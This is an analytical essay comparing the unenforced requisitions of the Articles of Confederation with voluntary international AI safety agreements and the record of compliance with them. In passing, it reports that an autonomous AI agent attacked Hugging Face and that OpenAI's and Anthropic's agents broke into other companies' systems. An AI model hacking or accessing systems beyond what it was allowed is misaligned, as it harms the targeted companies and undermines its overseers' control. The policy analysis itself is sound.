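# The Articles of Confederation as a precedent for international AI agreements without enforcement

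## What the Articles of Confederation set up, and why they are compared with AI agreements

The Articles of Confederation were the first constitution of the United States. The Continental Congress, which directed the war of independence against Britain, sent them to the thirteen states in November 1777. They were in force from March 1781 until March 1789, when government under the present Constitution began. Under the Articles, the central government was a single-chamber Congress that could declare war, make treaties and borrow money, but could not tax. It relied on requisitions, which were demands that each state supply a set share, or quota, of money and soldiers. Congress could not enforce these requisitions, and the states often fell short.

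International bodies that issue standards for training AI models or propose limits on the computing power used in training, but cannot make governments or companies follow them, are in a similar position to Congress under the Articles of Confederation. The question is what the American record implies for such bodies. The comparison is loose in places, because the thirteen states were allies in a war rather than rival powers, and because Congress mostly asked for money and men, whereas a body that proposes a limit on computing power is asking for restraint.

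The Articles required the consent of nine of the thirteen states for war, treaties, borrowing and spending, and of all thirteen for changes to the Articles themselves. Popular summaries often say, wrongly, that major decisions required unanimity.

### A wartime constitution

On 11 June 1776, three weeks before it declared independence, the Continental Congress resolved to appoint a committee to draft a plan of confederation. John Dickinson was the principal writer. Congress debated the plan at intervals for seventeen months, during which it twice left Philadelphia to avoid British troops. The delegates agreed on the final text on 15 November 1777, ordered three hundred printed copies, and two days later approved a cover letter to the states, according to a historical note that the U.S. House of Representatives publishes with the text. An encyclopedia entry, *Articles of Confederation* (2006),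 gives June 1778 as the date the text went to the states, but that June the delegates settled the form in which they would sign it.

Every state had to ratify the Articles before they could take effect. Eight delegations signed on 9 July 1778, and four more had done so by May 1779. Maryland then kept the Articles out of force for nearly two years. Its legislature had told its delegates not to sign until the states settled what would happen to the western lands that some of them claimed. It gave way in January 1781, when it found that the enemy was using the delay to spread talk of the Union breaking up. Maryland's delegates signed on 1 March 1781, and Congress met under its new powers the next day. The delegates had already been working largely by the unratified rules, so the change made little difference to their daily business.

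The drafters wanted a weak central government. Teaching American History, an educational publisher of historical documents, traces the main features of the Articles to colonial grievances: quarrels with royal governors led to a president who answered to the legislature, and anger at Parliament's taxes led to a central government with no direct power to tax. According to the 2006 encyclopedia entry, many of the drafters also thought that a general government should deal only with states, because one that bypassed the states to reward or punish individuals could destroy them, as they felt Britain had tried to destroy the colonies.

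### One assembly, thirteen votes

Each state legislature appointed between two and seven delegates a year, paid for their upkeep and could recall any of them at any time. A delegate could serve at most three years in any six. Each delegation had one vote, so Delaware had the same voting power as Virginia. But a state with only one delegate present could not vote.

The Articles created no separate executive. Congress chose one of its members to preside, and no member could do so for more than one year in any three. When Congress was in recess, a Committee of the States, with one delegate from each state, could use the powers Congress delegated to it, except those that required nine votes.

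The Articles also set up no general courts. Congress could create courts for piracy and for appeals over ships captured in war, and it had a procedure for settling disputes between states. If the two sides could not agree on judges, Congress named three people from every state, thirty-nine in all. The parties took turns striking names until thirteen were left, a draw by lot reduced these to between seven and nine, and any five of those could decide the case. Their judgment was "final and conclusive", according to the National Archives' *Articles of Confederation (1777)*, and it went into the records of Congress. But no officer was responsible for enforcing the judgment if the losing state ignored it.

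### What the states kept and what they owed

Under Article II, each state "retains its sovereignty, freedom and independence" and every power not expressly given to Congress. Article III describes the union as "a firm league of friendship" for common defence. Both passages read like the opening of a treaty of alliance between separate countries, though how far the states were separate countries is still disputed.

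Other clauses go well beyond an alliance. Under Article VI, a state needed the consent of Congress to make treaties or exchange ambassadors. It also needed consent to go to war, unless it faced invasion or an imminent attack. In peacetime it could not keep more warships or troops than Congress judged necessary for its defence. This last rule is the closest the Articles come to a limit on computing power, since it let a common body cap how much of a dangerous capability each member held.

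Under Article VIII, Congress estimated the cost of the war and the general welfare and divided the total among the states in proportion to the value of their surveyed land and the buildings on it. Each legislature was to levy its own taxes to raise its quota by a date that Congress set, and pay the proceeds into a common treasury. Congress never dealt with taxpayers directly. The only charge it could collect from the public was postage, limited to the cost of running the post office.

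Dougherty (2009) writes in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* that the framers adopted requisitions to divide the cost of the states' common interests. Alexander Hamilton, the best-known critic of the Articles, thought that no fixed rule could measure what a state was able to pay. He pointed out in *Federalist, no. 21* that Kings County in New York was far richer relative to Montgomery County than their land values or populations would suggest. A state that accepted the principle of requisitions could therefore still argue that its own quota was unfair.

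Article IX governed requisitions for soldiers, which were in proportion to each state's white inhabitants instead of its land. Congress set the number of men, and each legislature then had to recruit, clothe and arm its quota at federal expense and march it to the appointed place. Under Article IX, these requisitions "shall be binding", but the Articles do not use those words for requisitions of money. The duty to pay rests on Article VIII, under which the states "shall" supply the treasury, and on Article XIII, under which every state "shall abide by the determinations" of Congress on matters within its powers. Even the duty to supply troops was limited, because if Congress asked one state for extra men to make up for another, that state's legislature could decide how many it could safely spare.

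### Nine states to act, thirteen to amend

Article IX ends with the list of decisions that needed the consent of nine states. Besides war and treaties, the list covers coining and printing money, borrowing, appropriating funds, fixing the size of the army and navy, and choosing a commander in chief. Other questions needed a majority, which meant seven states. Because the nine-state rule required nine consents however many delegations were present, an absence had the same effect as a no vote, and any five states could block a measure.

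Congress also needed the votes of nine states to "ascertain the sums and expenses necessary," and so to set the total of a money requisition. Delegates from at least nine of the states that would have to pay had therefore agreed to every such demand. A state could later refuse to pay even if its own delegates had voted for the requisition.

Amending the Articles was harder. Article XIII required Congress to agree to any change and every state legislature to then confirm it (the unanimity rule), and every attempt to use this procedure failed. A formal procedure for amending a constitution was unusual at the time. The drafters may not have thought unanimity hopeless, since colonial communities had often reached broad agreement after long deliberation.

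### A duty with no penalty behind it

The states were legally bound to meet a requisition, but nothing happened to a state that did not. Hamilton, writing as Publius, gave the classic description in *The Federalist 15*, a newspaper essay of 1 December 1787. He wrote that the resolutions of Congress on men and money were in theory laws, "constitutionally binding on the members of the Union", but in practice were "mere recommendations" that the states followed or ignored as they liked.

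The text of the Articles supports Hamilton's account of the law, although he was campaigning for the Constitution that would replace them and had reason to make them look bad. Congress could not fine a state or suspend its privileges, and no clause gave it the right to use force against one. Hamilton considered whether such a right might be implied, and found that this would conflict with Article II, which left to the states every power the Articles did not expressly give Congress. Modern scholars also accept his claim that requisitions were a legal duty. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty 1999), a study of how the states responded to an armed uprising in Massachusetts, contrasts the states' "constitutional obligations" with their incentive to withhold money.

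Legally, a requisition was more than advice, although Hamilton argued that a law without a penalty is nothing more. A requisition fixed a sum and a date, and a state that missed them was in default, as it would not have been for ignoring advice. The default gave the other states grounds for complaint. People at the time knew the difference and used it in the peace treaty with Britain, reprinted in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 15*. In Article 4, the two countries undertook that creditors on either side would meet no legal obstacle in recovering their debts. Article 5, on the property that the states had confiscated from British subjects and Loyalists, says only that Congress would "earnestly recommend" that the legislatures provide for its return. That obliged Congress to raise the matter but left the legislatures free to decide, as Lumen Learning's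 *The Treaty of Paris* explains.

Virginia's conduct is more favourable to Hamilton's view. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Virginia and the Treaty of Paris (1783)*, the state was unwilling to see British merchants repaid in sterling, which the treaty firmly promised, or to return Loyalist property, which the treaty only recommended. One state's response to one treaty proves little about requisitions in general, but it is a reason to doubt that binding words achieve much without enforcement.

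### The comparison with AI

Rufo Guerreschi and Roberto Savio, who campaign for a global body to govern AI, draw the American parallel explicitly, but they focus mainly on how the Articles were replaced. In 1786 delegates from five states met at Annapolis and called for the convention that wrote the Constitution in 1787. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention...* (2024) proposes that as few as seven countries could start a similar process, leading to a charter that would bind the participants once 65 per cent of them had ratified it. Guerreschi and Savio also note that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken of the 1787 convention as an ideal model. They assume that the Articles were inadequate and do not examine how requisitions worked or why states failed to meet them, although this is the part of the history most relevant to a body without enforcement powers.

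Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that most international institutions lack the means to constrain states and companies on AI, and the United Nations generally cannot override sovereign governments on technology. A recent example of an agreement made under these conditions is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories "commit" to meeting safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, sharing information about serious incidents and evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The declaration contains no penalty for signatories that do none of this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

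Such a declaration is a public promise, which is stronger than a recommendation but lacks the legal force of a requisition. A government that declines a recommendation, such as one to cap the computing power used in training, breaks no obligation. Congress had more legal authority than a body that can only recommend, yet the states still left its demands unmet.

Critics of the Articles and critics of AI declarations both complain of "no enforcement". The phrase can mean that members have no binding duty, that nobody can tell whether they have complied, or that nothing happens to them if they have not. Each problem needs its own remedy. A treaty can turn advice into a binding duty and still leave breaches undetected or unpunished, and inspectors can detect a breach without having the power to punish it.

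The Articles gave the states duties but set no penalty for neglecting them. Congress could usually tell when a state had fallen short, because the money or men it owed did not arrive. A limit on computing power would be harder to check, because a training run takes place inside a data centre and other governments may have no way of knowing how large it was. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes verification, the means of finding out whether another party is keeping its word, a key part of its plan to restrict the scale of AI training.

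## What present AI agreements ask of governments and companies, and whether they have been kept

Unlike a requisition, which went to all thirteen states, the AI agreements in place in December 2026 cover only the parties that chose to sign, and few of them name an amount or a date. Nearly all are voluntary agreements, meaning that a signatory that ignores the text faces no legal or material penalty under it. Four examples show the range:

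| Agreement | Signatories | How it binds them | Who checks | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | 20 companies | They "commit" to publish and follow safety frameworks | The companies, which promise to be open about their progress | None |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Washington, September 2026) | Six companies and the US president | Voluntary steps that the president calls "morally binding" | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board | None |
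| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | They "commit" to some measures and "recognize" the value of others | National authorities and independent evaluators | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States, which must also ratify it | Binding in international law | The parties, through reports and a regular conference | No fine or sanction |

### The Paris Declaration

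The governments that signed in Paris were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to the text on Government.nl. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, so some leading developers signed the declaration even though their own government did not.

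In one of the agreement's firmest promises, the signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a shared repository open to the public. Outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists and who has contributed to it. But each signatory decides which of its findings are sensitive, and the contents listed for the repository, such as testing protocols and risk assessments, are only suggestions.

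Developers also commit to disclose what their models can do, where the models fall short and what risks they know of. On the natural reading, that promise is unqualified. Their promise to support testing by independent evaluators is much weaker, because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and only so far as it is consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside testers little access today could continue to do so without breaking its promise.

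The promise closest to a restraint on development commits developers to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model they control, "including during training and internal use". It therefore covers unreleased models. Developers must be able to stop a training run, but they decide whether ever to do so. The promise does not cover copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines, because developers do not control those.

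The declaration's strongest language, "strict compliance", applies to the commitment on national safety standards. That commitment is only as strong as the standards each government sets, and a government can set lenient ones or none at all. Governments themselves make one firm promise, which is to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

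Other passages use weaker verbs. Policy makers "recognize the need" to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage. Developers "acknowledge the risk" that users will strip the safeguards out of a model, but make no specific promise about it. The detail falls furthest short of the heading on incidents. The signatories say they are committed to information sharing and early warning, but in the next sentence they only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

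The declaration sets no deadlines and creates no joint body to collect the results. It mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies that test AI models. The network's role is to make test methods and results easier to compare between countries, and the declaration gives it no mandate to inspect anyone.

### Other declarations, forums and treaties

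The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies have worked on AI since 2023 through the Hiroshima process. It produced a code of conduct with eleven commitments for developers, but companies have not signed the code as they have signed some national pledges (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The process also has a framework through which companies report on their own practice. Governments updated that framework in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the process (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

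The New Delhi Declaration came out of the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, after earlier summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) welcome the growing attendance but find that the series still runs on informal rules, an agenda set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. Under that arrangement, no permanent staff are responsible for asking the previous summit's signatories what they did.

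The United Nations has the widest membership. Its General Assembly approved a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, and the first session was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session produced a summary, written by its two chairs, of themes and areas of agreement. A scientific panel of forty members also presented its first report there, but the panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The UN process has therefore not yet produced any recommendation on AI safety. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

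China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so its purpose, at least as its founders present it, is more to spread AI than to restrain it.

Unlike the declarations, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law places duties in international law on the states that ratify it. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The parties must report on what they have done to carry it out, and they meet in a Conference of the Parties to review how it is working. The convention provides for no fines and leaves disputes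 between parties to negotiation or other peaceful means. It is therefore closer to a requisition under the Articles than any of the declarations are. However, it deals with the effect of AI systems on rights and democratic institutions, and largely excludes national security.

### The positions of Britain, the United States and China

At a Security Council meeting on AI that France convened on 23 September 2026, the heads of AI companies asked governments for rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common standards for testing models and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for common standards, and for fast and accurate reporting of incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global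 cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company an autonomous AI agent had attacked in July, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council the company heads were right to say they could not prevent disaster alone. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and intends to use the position to seek a single set of global standards. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said concerns about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against rival blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models.

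China's representatives had been more explicit a year earlier, when they backed norms and standards reached by international consensus. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, attributes this partly to self-interest, since UN-based rules offer China a way to dilute American influence. CSIS finds China's position broadly consistent over several years. The American position has changed. Under President Biden, the United States supported the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Council of Europe treaty. In 2025, the Trump administration declined to sign that year's Paris summit declaration and then rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When a declaration rests on goodwill, a new government can drop its predecessor's promises without breaking any law.

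The United States and China matter more to the declaration than a count of signatures suggests. The UN scientific panel estimated that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Some of that capacity belongs to or serves companies that signed in Paris, but the governments with legal power over roughly nine-tenths of the total are not part of the declaration.

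The United States and China have agreed on only one practical step, a channel for handling AI incidents, which they decided to set up during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. A few days later, President Trump made clear that he wanted little more: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

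### What companies have pledged

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contain the most demanding promise that AI companies have made together. Sixteen developers signed at the summit, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, that set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable and explained how it would stay below them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

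Taken literally, that is a promise to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. The equivalent under the Articles would have been for each state to set its own quota and audit its own payment.

The American pledge of 29 September 2026 commits companies to less but is easier to check. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised to build "robust internal controls" over their models, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the findings. The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) connects this promise to reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had broken into other companies'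 systems. Trump told reporters that the agreement was "almost like a constitution", but he announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. A company can keep such a pledge without changing what it does.

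The September text had no dates, but in early December the companies and a White House task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The White House's wording on board oversight is weaker. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had found anything.

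Deadlines give outsiders something to check, as due dates did for requisitions. In January anyone will be able to ask which companies have named an auditor, but it is less clear what will happen to a company that has not. When the task force began work in October, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", in a message reported by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Two months later nobody outside the administration knew what consequences, if any, a missed deadline would bring, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

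The same administration has avoided compulsion elsewhere. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the federal government up to thirty days' access to a new model before release, and expressly rules out any licensing requirement.

The newest pledge is the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies signed in December 2026, after two months of negotiation that began when King Charles III invited them to a meeting in Scotland. The ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding they are. Even if they are binding, principles this broad would be hard to enforce, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a model was transparent by design.

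### How far companies have kept their promises

The fullest study of compliance covers an older set of promises, the eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. Wang and colleagues broke these into thirty yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had done what each indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

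The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple scored 13. The companies that signed in the first round, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments. If so, part of the score reflects which companies chose to sign first and is weak evidence of what signing changed.

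Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The study gives the average as 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports. Companies also did badly on sharing safety information with governments, where only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which a company would also want its customers to know. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound, 92 per cent, is inflated because companies that made no such models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

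A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private, so the true rate of compliance could be higher than 53 per cent. It could also be lower, because the researchers gave credit for modest steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

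This uncertainty arises because the White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments, which left the researchers to rely on what the companies chose to publish. Under the Articles, Congress could see for itself whether the states had paid the money it requisitioned.

The first test of the Seoul commitments was whether a company had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs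 on devices. Counting those two would also give a total of eight. Mistral later signed the Paris Declaration.

The twelve frameworks that did appear vary in quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest at 8, with a median of 18. The scores measure written commitments, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. The criteria are also stricter than anything the companies signed in Seoul, so a low score does not prove a breach. It may be fairer to compare each framework with the best practices companies have already adopted. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

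All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Measurable thresholds are central to the Seoul promise, because without them no one can show that a company has crossed its limit. Most frameworks also left the decision to pause development to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider". Several measured risk relative to competitors, which would allow one company to relax its safeguards because another had done so. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

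Two jurisdictions have begun to give companies' safety frameworks legal weight. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, although the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. SB 53 is the clearest case so far of a government attaching a penalty to a voluntary promise, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

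### No agreement limits computing power

None of the agreements above limits how much computing power a developer may use to train a model or hold in one place. International texts that mention computing power mostly support expanding it. The chairs' summary of the UN dialogue records calls for greater investment in computing power, particularly for developing countries. In June 2026 the United States and thirty-four other countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes computing power as part of the "physical backbone" of AI. The American-led Pax Silica declaration, in the text provided by the Government of Lithuania, encourages its signatories to cooperate on supply chains that include "compute and semiconductors".

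Researchers have drafted treaties that would cap compute, but no government has put one into force, so there is no record of compliance with a compute limit. The record on existing AI pledges may overstate how well such a limit would be kept. Companies have done best at promises that required little of them or helped sell their products, and worse at those that opened them to outside scrutiny. A compute limit would require more than any of these pledges, because a developer that kept it would have to train a smaller model than it could afford, while its rivals might not do the same.

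## Requisitions: how much money and how many soldiers the states supplied

Requisitions, unlike compute limits, have left a detailed record of compliance. By mid-1786 the states had paid about 42 per cent of the money Congress had called for. Between 1777 and 1780 they supplied roughly 60 per cent of the soldiers it requested. Both percentages depend heavily on what counts as a demand and what counts as a payment.

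### The levy of August 1786

Congress began a requisition by estimating how much it needed. On 2 August 1786 it resolved that it needed 3,777,062 dollars for the year, according to the text in Documenting the American South, an online archive at the University of North Carolina. About 447,000 dollars, or 12 per cent, was for running the government, including a small army. The rest was for creditors, with 1.72 million dollars for foreign loans and 1.61 million for a year's interest on debts to Americans.

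Congress wanted 2,170,430 dollars of the total in specie (gold and silver coin). The states could pay the rest in indents, paper certificates for the interest that Congress owed to its American creditors. Creditors received indents instead of coin and could use them to pay state taxes, and the states then passed them on to Congress. But a state earned credit for its indents only if it also sent a proportional amount of specie.

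Congress tried to use the indents as leverage. It told its loan officer in each state not to issue the certificates until the legislature had voted enough taxes to meet the requisition. A state that had not collected its full share of indents by 1 July 1787 was to make up the difference in coin. But the loan officers issued the indents whether or not the legislature had voted the taxes.

Congress then divided the total among the states. Article VIII called for quotas based on land values, but Congress had no reliable valuation. Grubb (2008), in *The Distribution of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780*, compared the quotas Congress set between 1775 and 1783 with modern population estimates and found that the quotas roughly followed population throughout, whatever rule was supposed to be in force.

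In April 1783 Congress proposed amending the Articles to base each state's share of requisitions on population, counting each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person. Grubb treats this as a change that Congress made, but it needed the consent of every state, and a list in Documenting the American South shows only eight that had agreed, the latest in July 1785. Congress used the new proportions anyway. Virginia's share of the 1786 levy was 17.1 per cent, Massachusetts's 15.0 and Georgia's 1.1, the same as in the quotas of April 1783.

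The Board of Treasury, the commissioners who managed Congress's finances, then wrote to ask each governor to lay the demand before his legislature. The 1786 levy was due on 1 January 1787, which gave the states five months to pass a tax, collect it and send the proceeds. The Board knew this process was slow, and when it sent out the previous year's requisition, it had warned that the late date ruled out any relief for several months (letter in Documenting the American South).

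Congress called the levy "obligatory on the States", but the legislatures treated it as a request. *The Rise of the Righteous Anger* (Johnson, 2005) reports that some ignored requisitions and others returned them for amendment. New Jersey rejected one, arguing that its people already paid duties on goods that came through New York and Philadelphia. A textbook chapter from Macmillan adds that New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the requisition of 1785. Rhode Island and New Jersey also wanted to pay in state paper money instead of specie, but Congress could not use it and refused it in September 1786.

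### How much of the money arrived

The Board of Treasury sent the governors a summary of the whole account with the 1786 levy. Its circular, in Documenting the American South, contains the figures that most accounts of the requisitions rely on:

| Item | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Called for since 1 September 1782 | 11,977,062 |
| Paid in specie by 31 December 1783 | 1,329,009 |
| Paid in specie from then to 30 June 1786 | 1,382,995 |
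| Paid in indents by 30 June 1786 | 741,806 |
| Unpaid on 30 June 1786 | 8,523,252 |

On these figures the states had paid 3.45 million dollars, or 29 per cent. However, the total of 11,977,062 dollars includes the levy of 2 August 1786, which Congress had not yet made on 30 June and which was not due until the following January. The total is exactly the sum of the 1.2 million that Congress asked for in September 1782, the 4 million it pursued from the levy of October 1781, the 3 million it called for in September 1785 and the 3,777,062 it added in August 1786. Nourse's *Schedule of requisitions on the several states by the United States* (1786), a Treasury table of the balances due on 30 June, also lists the August levy.

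Excluding that levy, Congress had called for 8.2 million dollars and the states had paid 42 per cent. The total still includes the 1785 requisition, which was barely overdue. A committee report held by the Library of Congress set the following May as the date for payment.

In another respect, 42 per cent is generous, because the states' record against the original timetable was much worse. Congress levied 8 million dollars in October 1781, then postponed half of it when returns were poor. The 3 million it called for in 1785 was three-quarters of the postponed half, money it had first demanded four years earlier. An early account of the 8 million levy, in Documenting the American South, shows receipts of 422,161 dollars, about 5 per cent. Rhode Island had paid the largest share of its quota, 17 per cent, and four states had paid nothing, although South Carolina and Georgia had fed the southern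 army and were waiting for the Treasury to credit them.

*Financial History* (2017), the magazine of the Museum of American Finance, puts compliance at roughly 50 per cent in 1781 and 1782. This is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's figures for coin, but it may include payments in goods and paper, which were common during the war. The official estimates for coin alone agree fairly well. In February 1786 a committee of Congress estimated that the states had paid 2.46 million dollars since 1781 (Massachusetts Historical Society, *Papers of John Adams*, volume 18), and four months later the Board of Treasury's total was 2.71 million.

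The Board also compared the coin it had received with the cost of the government. It started with receipts of 1.38 million dollars from 1784 to mid-1786 and subtracted 256,445 for supplies from South Carolina that the Treasury had agreed to count as specie. That left 1,126,550 dollars. The Board put the cost of government over the same period at 1,087,518, leaving a surplus of 39,032 dollars. (The cost items printed in the circular add up to about 2,000 dollars less, which would make the surplus slightly larger.) The foreign-debt portion of the August levy was more than forty times that surplus.

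So the requisitions could support a small peacetime government but not service its debts. Congress had filled the gap with foreign loans, which the Board called "the prop of public credit" in its 1785 letter, and had spent them by then. The Board warned in the 1786 circular that the union would break up unless the states found a better way to supply the treasury. It partly blamed the states for mixing federal taxes with their own and relying too much on direct taxes.

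The August levy brought in very little. Financial History (2015) puts the yield at 2 per cent, which would be about 75,000 dollars, while Johnson gives a total of 663 dollars. Some payments arrived late, so the two figures may come from different dates. A later letter from the Board, in Documenting the American South, is consistent with either figure. By the middle of 1787 the states owed 3,668,203 dollars in specie, three-quarters of all the coin Congress had called for since April 1784. The Board told the governor of North Carolina that his state was "so particularly delinquent" that it would share the blame for whatever followed.

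Despite both figures, the states were still paying the debt, but they were more willing to pay their own citizens in paper than to send coin to Congress. Since 1782, Pennsylvania had been paying interest to creditors who lived there in certificates, which it accepted for taxes and then claimed as credit against its requisitions. In 1787 Congress stopped requiring specie alongside indents, and the states sent in about 370,000 dollars in indents that year and more than a million the next.

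This also limited what Congress could know. The Treasury could count the coin it received, but Congress depended on the states' own reports for what they paid at home. In 1785 the Board admitted that it could not tell from its books how much the states had paid on the requisition of September 1782, which was for interest on the debt. The states had sent no reports, and the Board could only suppose that most had paid nothing.

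### Soldiers

Grubb's troop figures come from a 1790 report by Henry Knox, the secretary of war. They cover the Continental army, which Congress commanded, in the years before all the states had ratified the Articles.

| Year | Men supplied | Share of quota met, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1777 | 34,820 | 46% |
| 1778 | 32,899 | 73% |
| 1779 | 27,699 | 66% |
| 1780 | 21,015 | 50% |

The figure of 46 per cent for 1777 is probably too low. It would require a total quota of nearly 76,000 men, but elsewhere in the same paper Grubb gives the quota as 59,840, which matches his percentages for the individual states. With that quota, the states met 58 per cent.

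Whichever figure is right, the compliance rate rose in 1778 because Congress had reduced the total quota to 44,892 men. The states supplied about 1,900 fewer men than the year before. A compliance rate can rise because members do more or because the common body asks for less, and the percentage alone does not show which happened. Similarly, if an AI standards body relaxed its threshold for classifying a model as dangerous, more developers would comply without changing anything they did.

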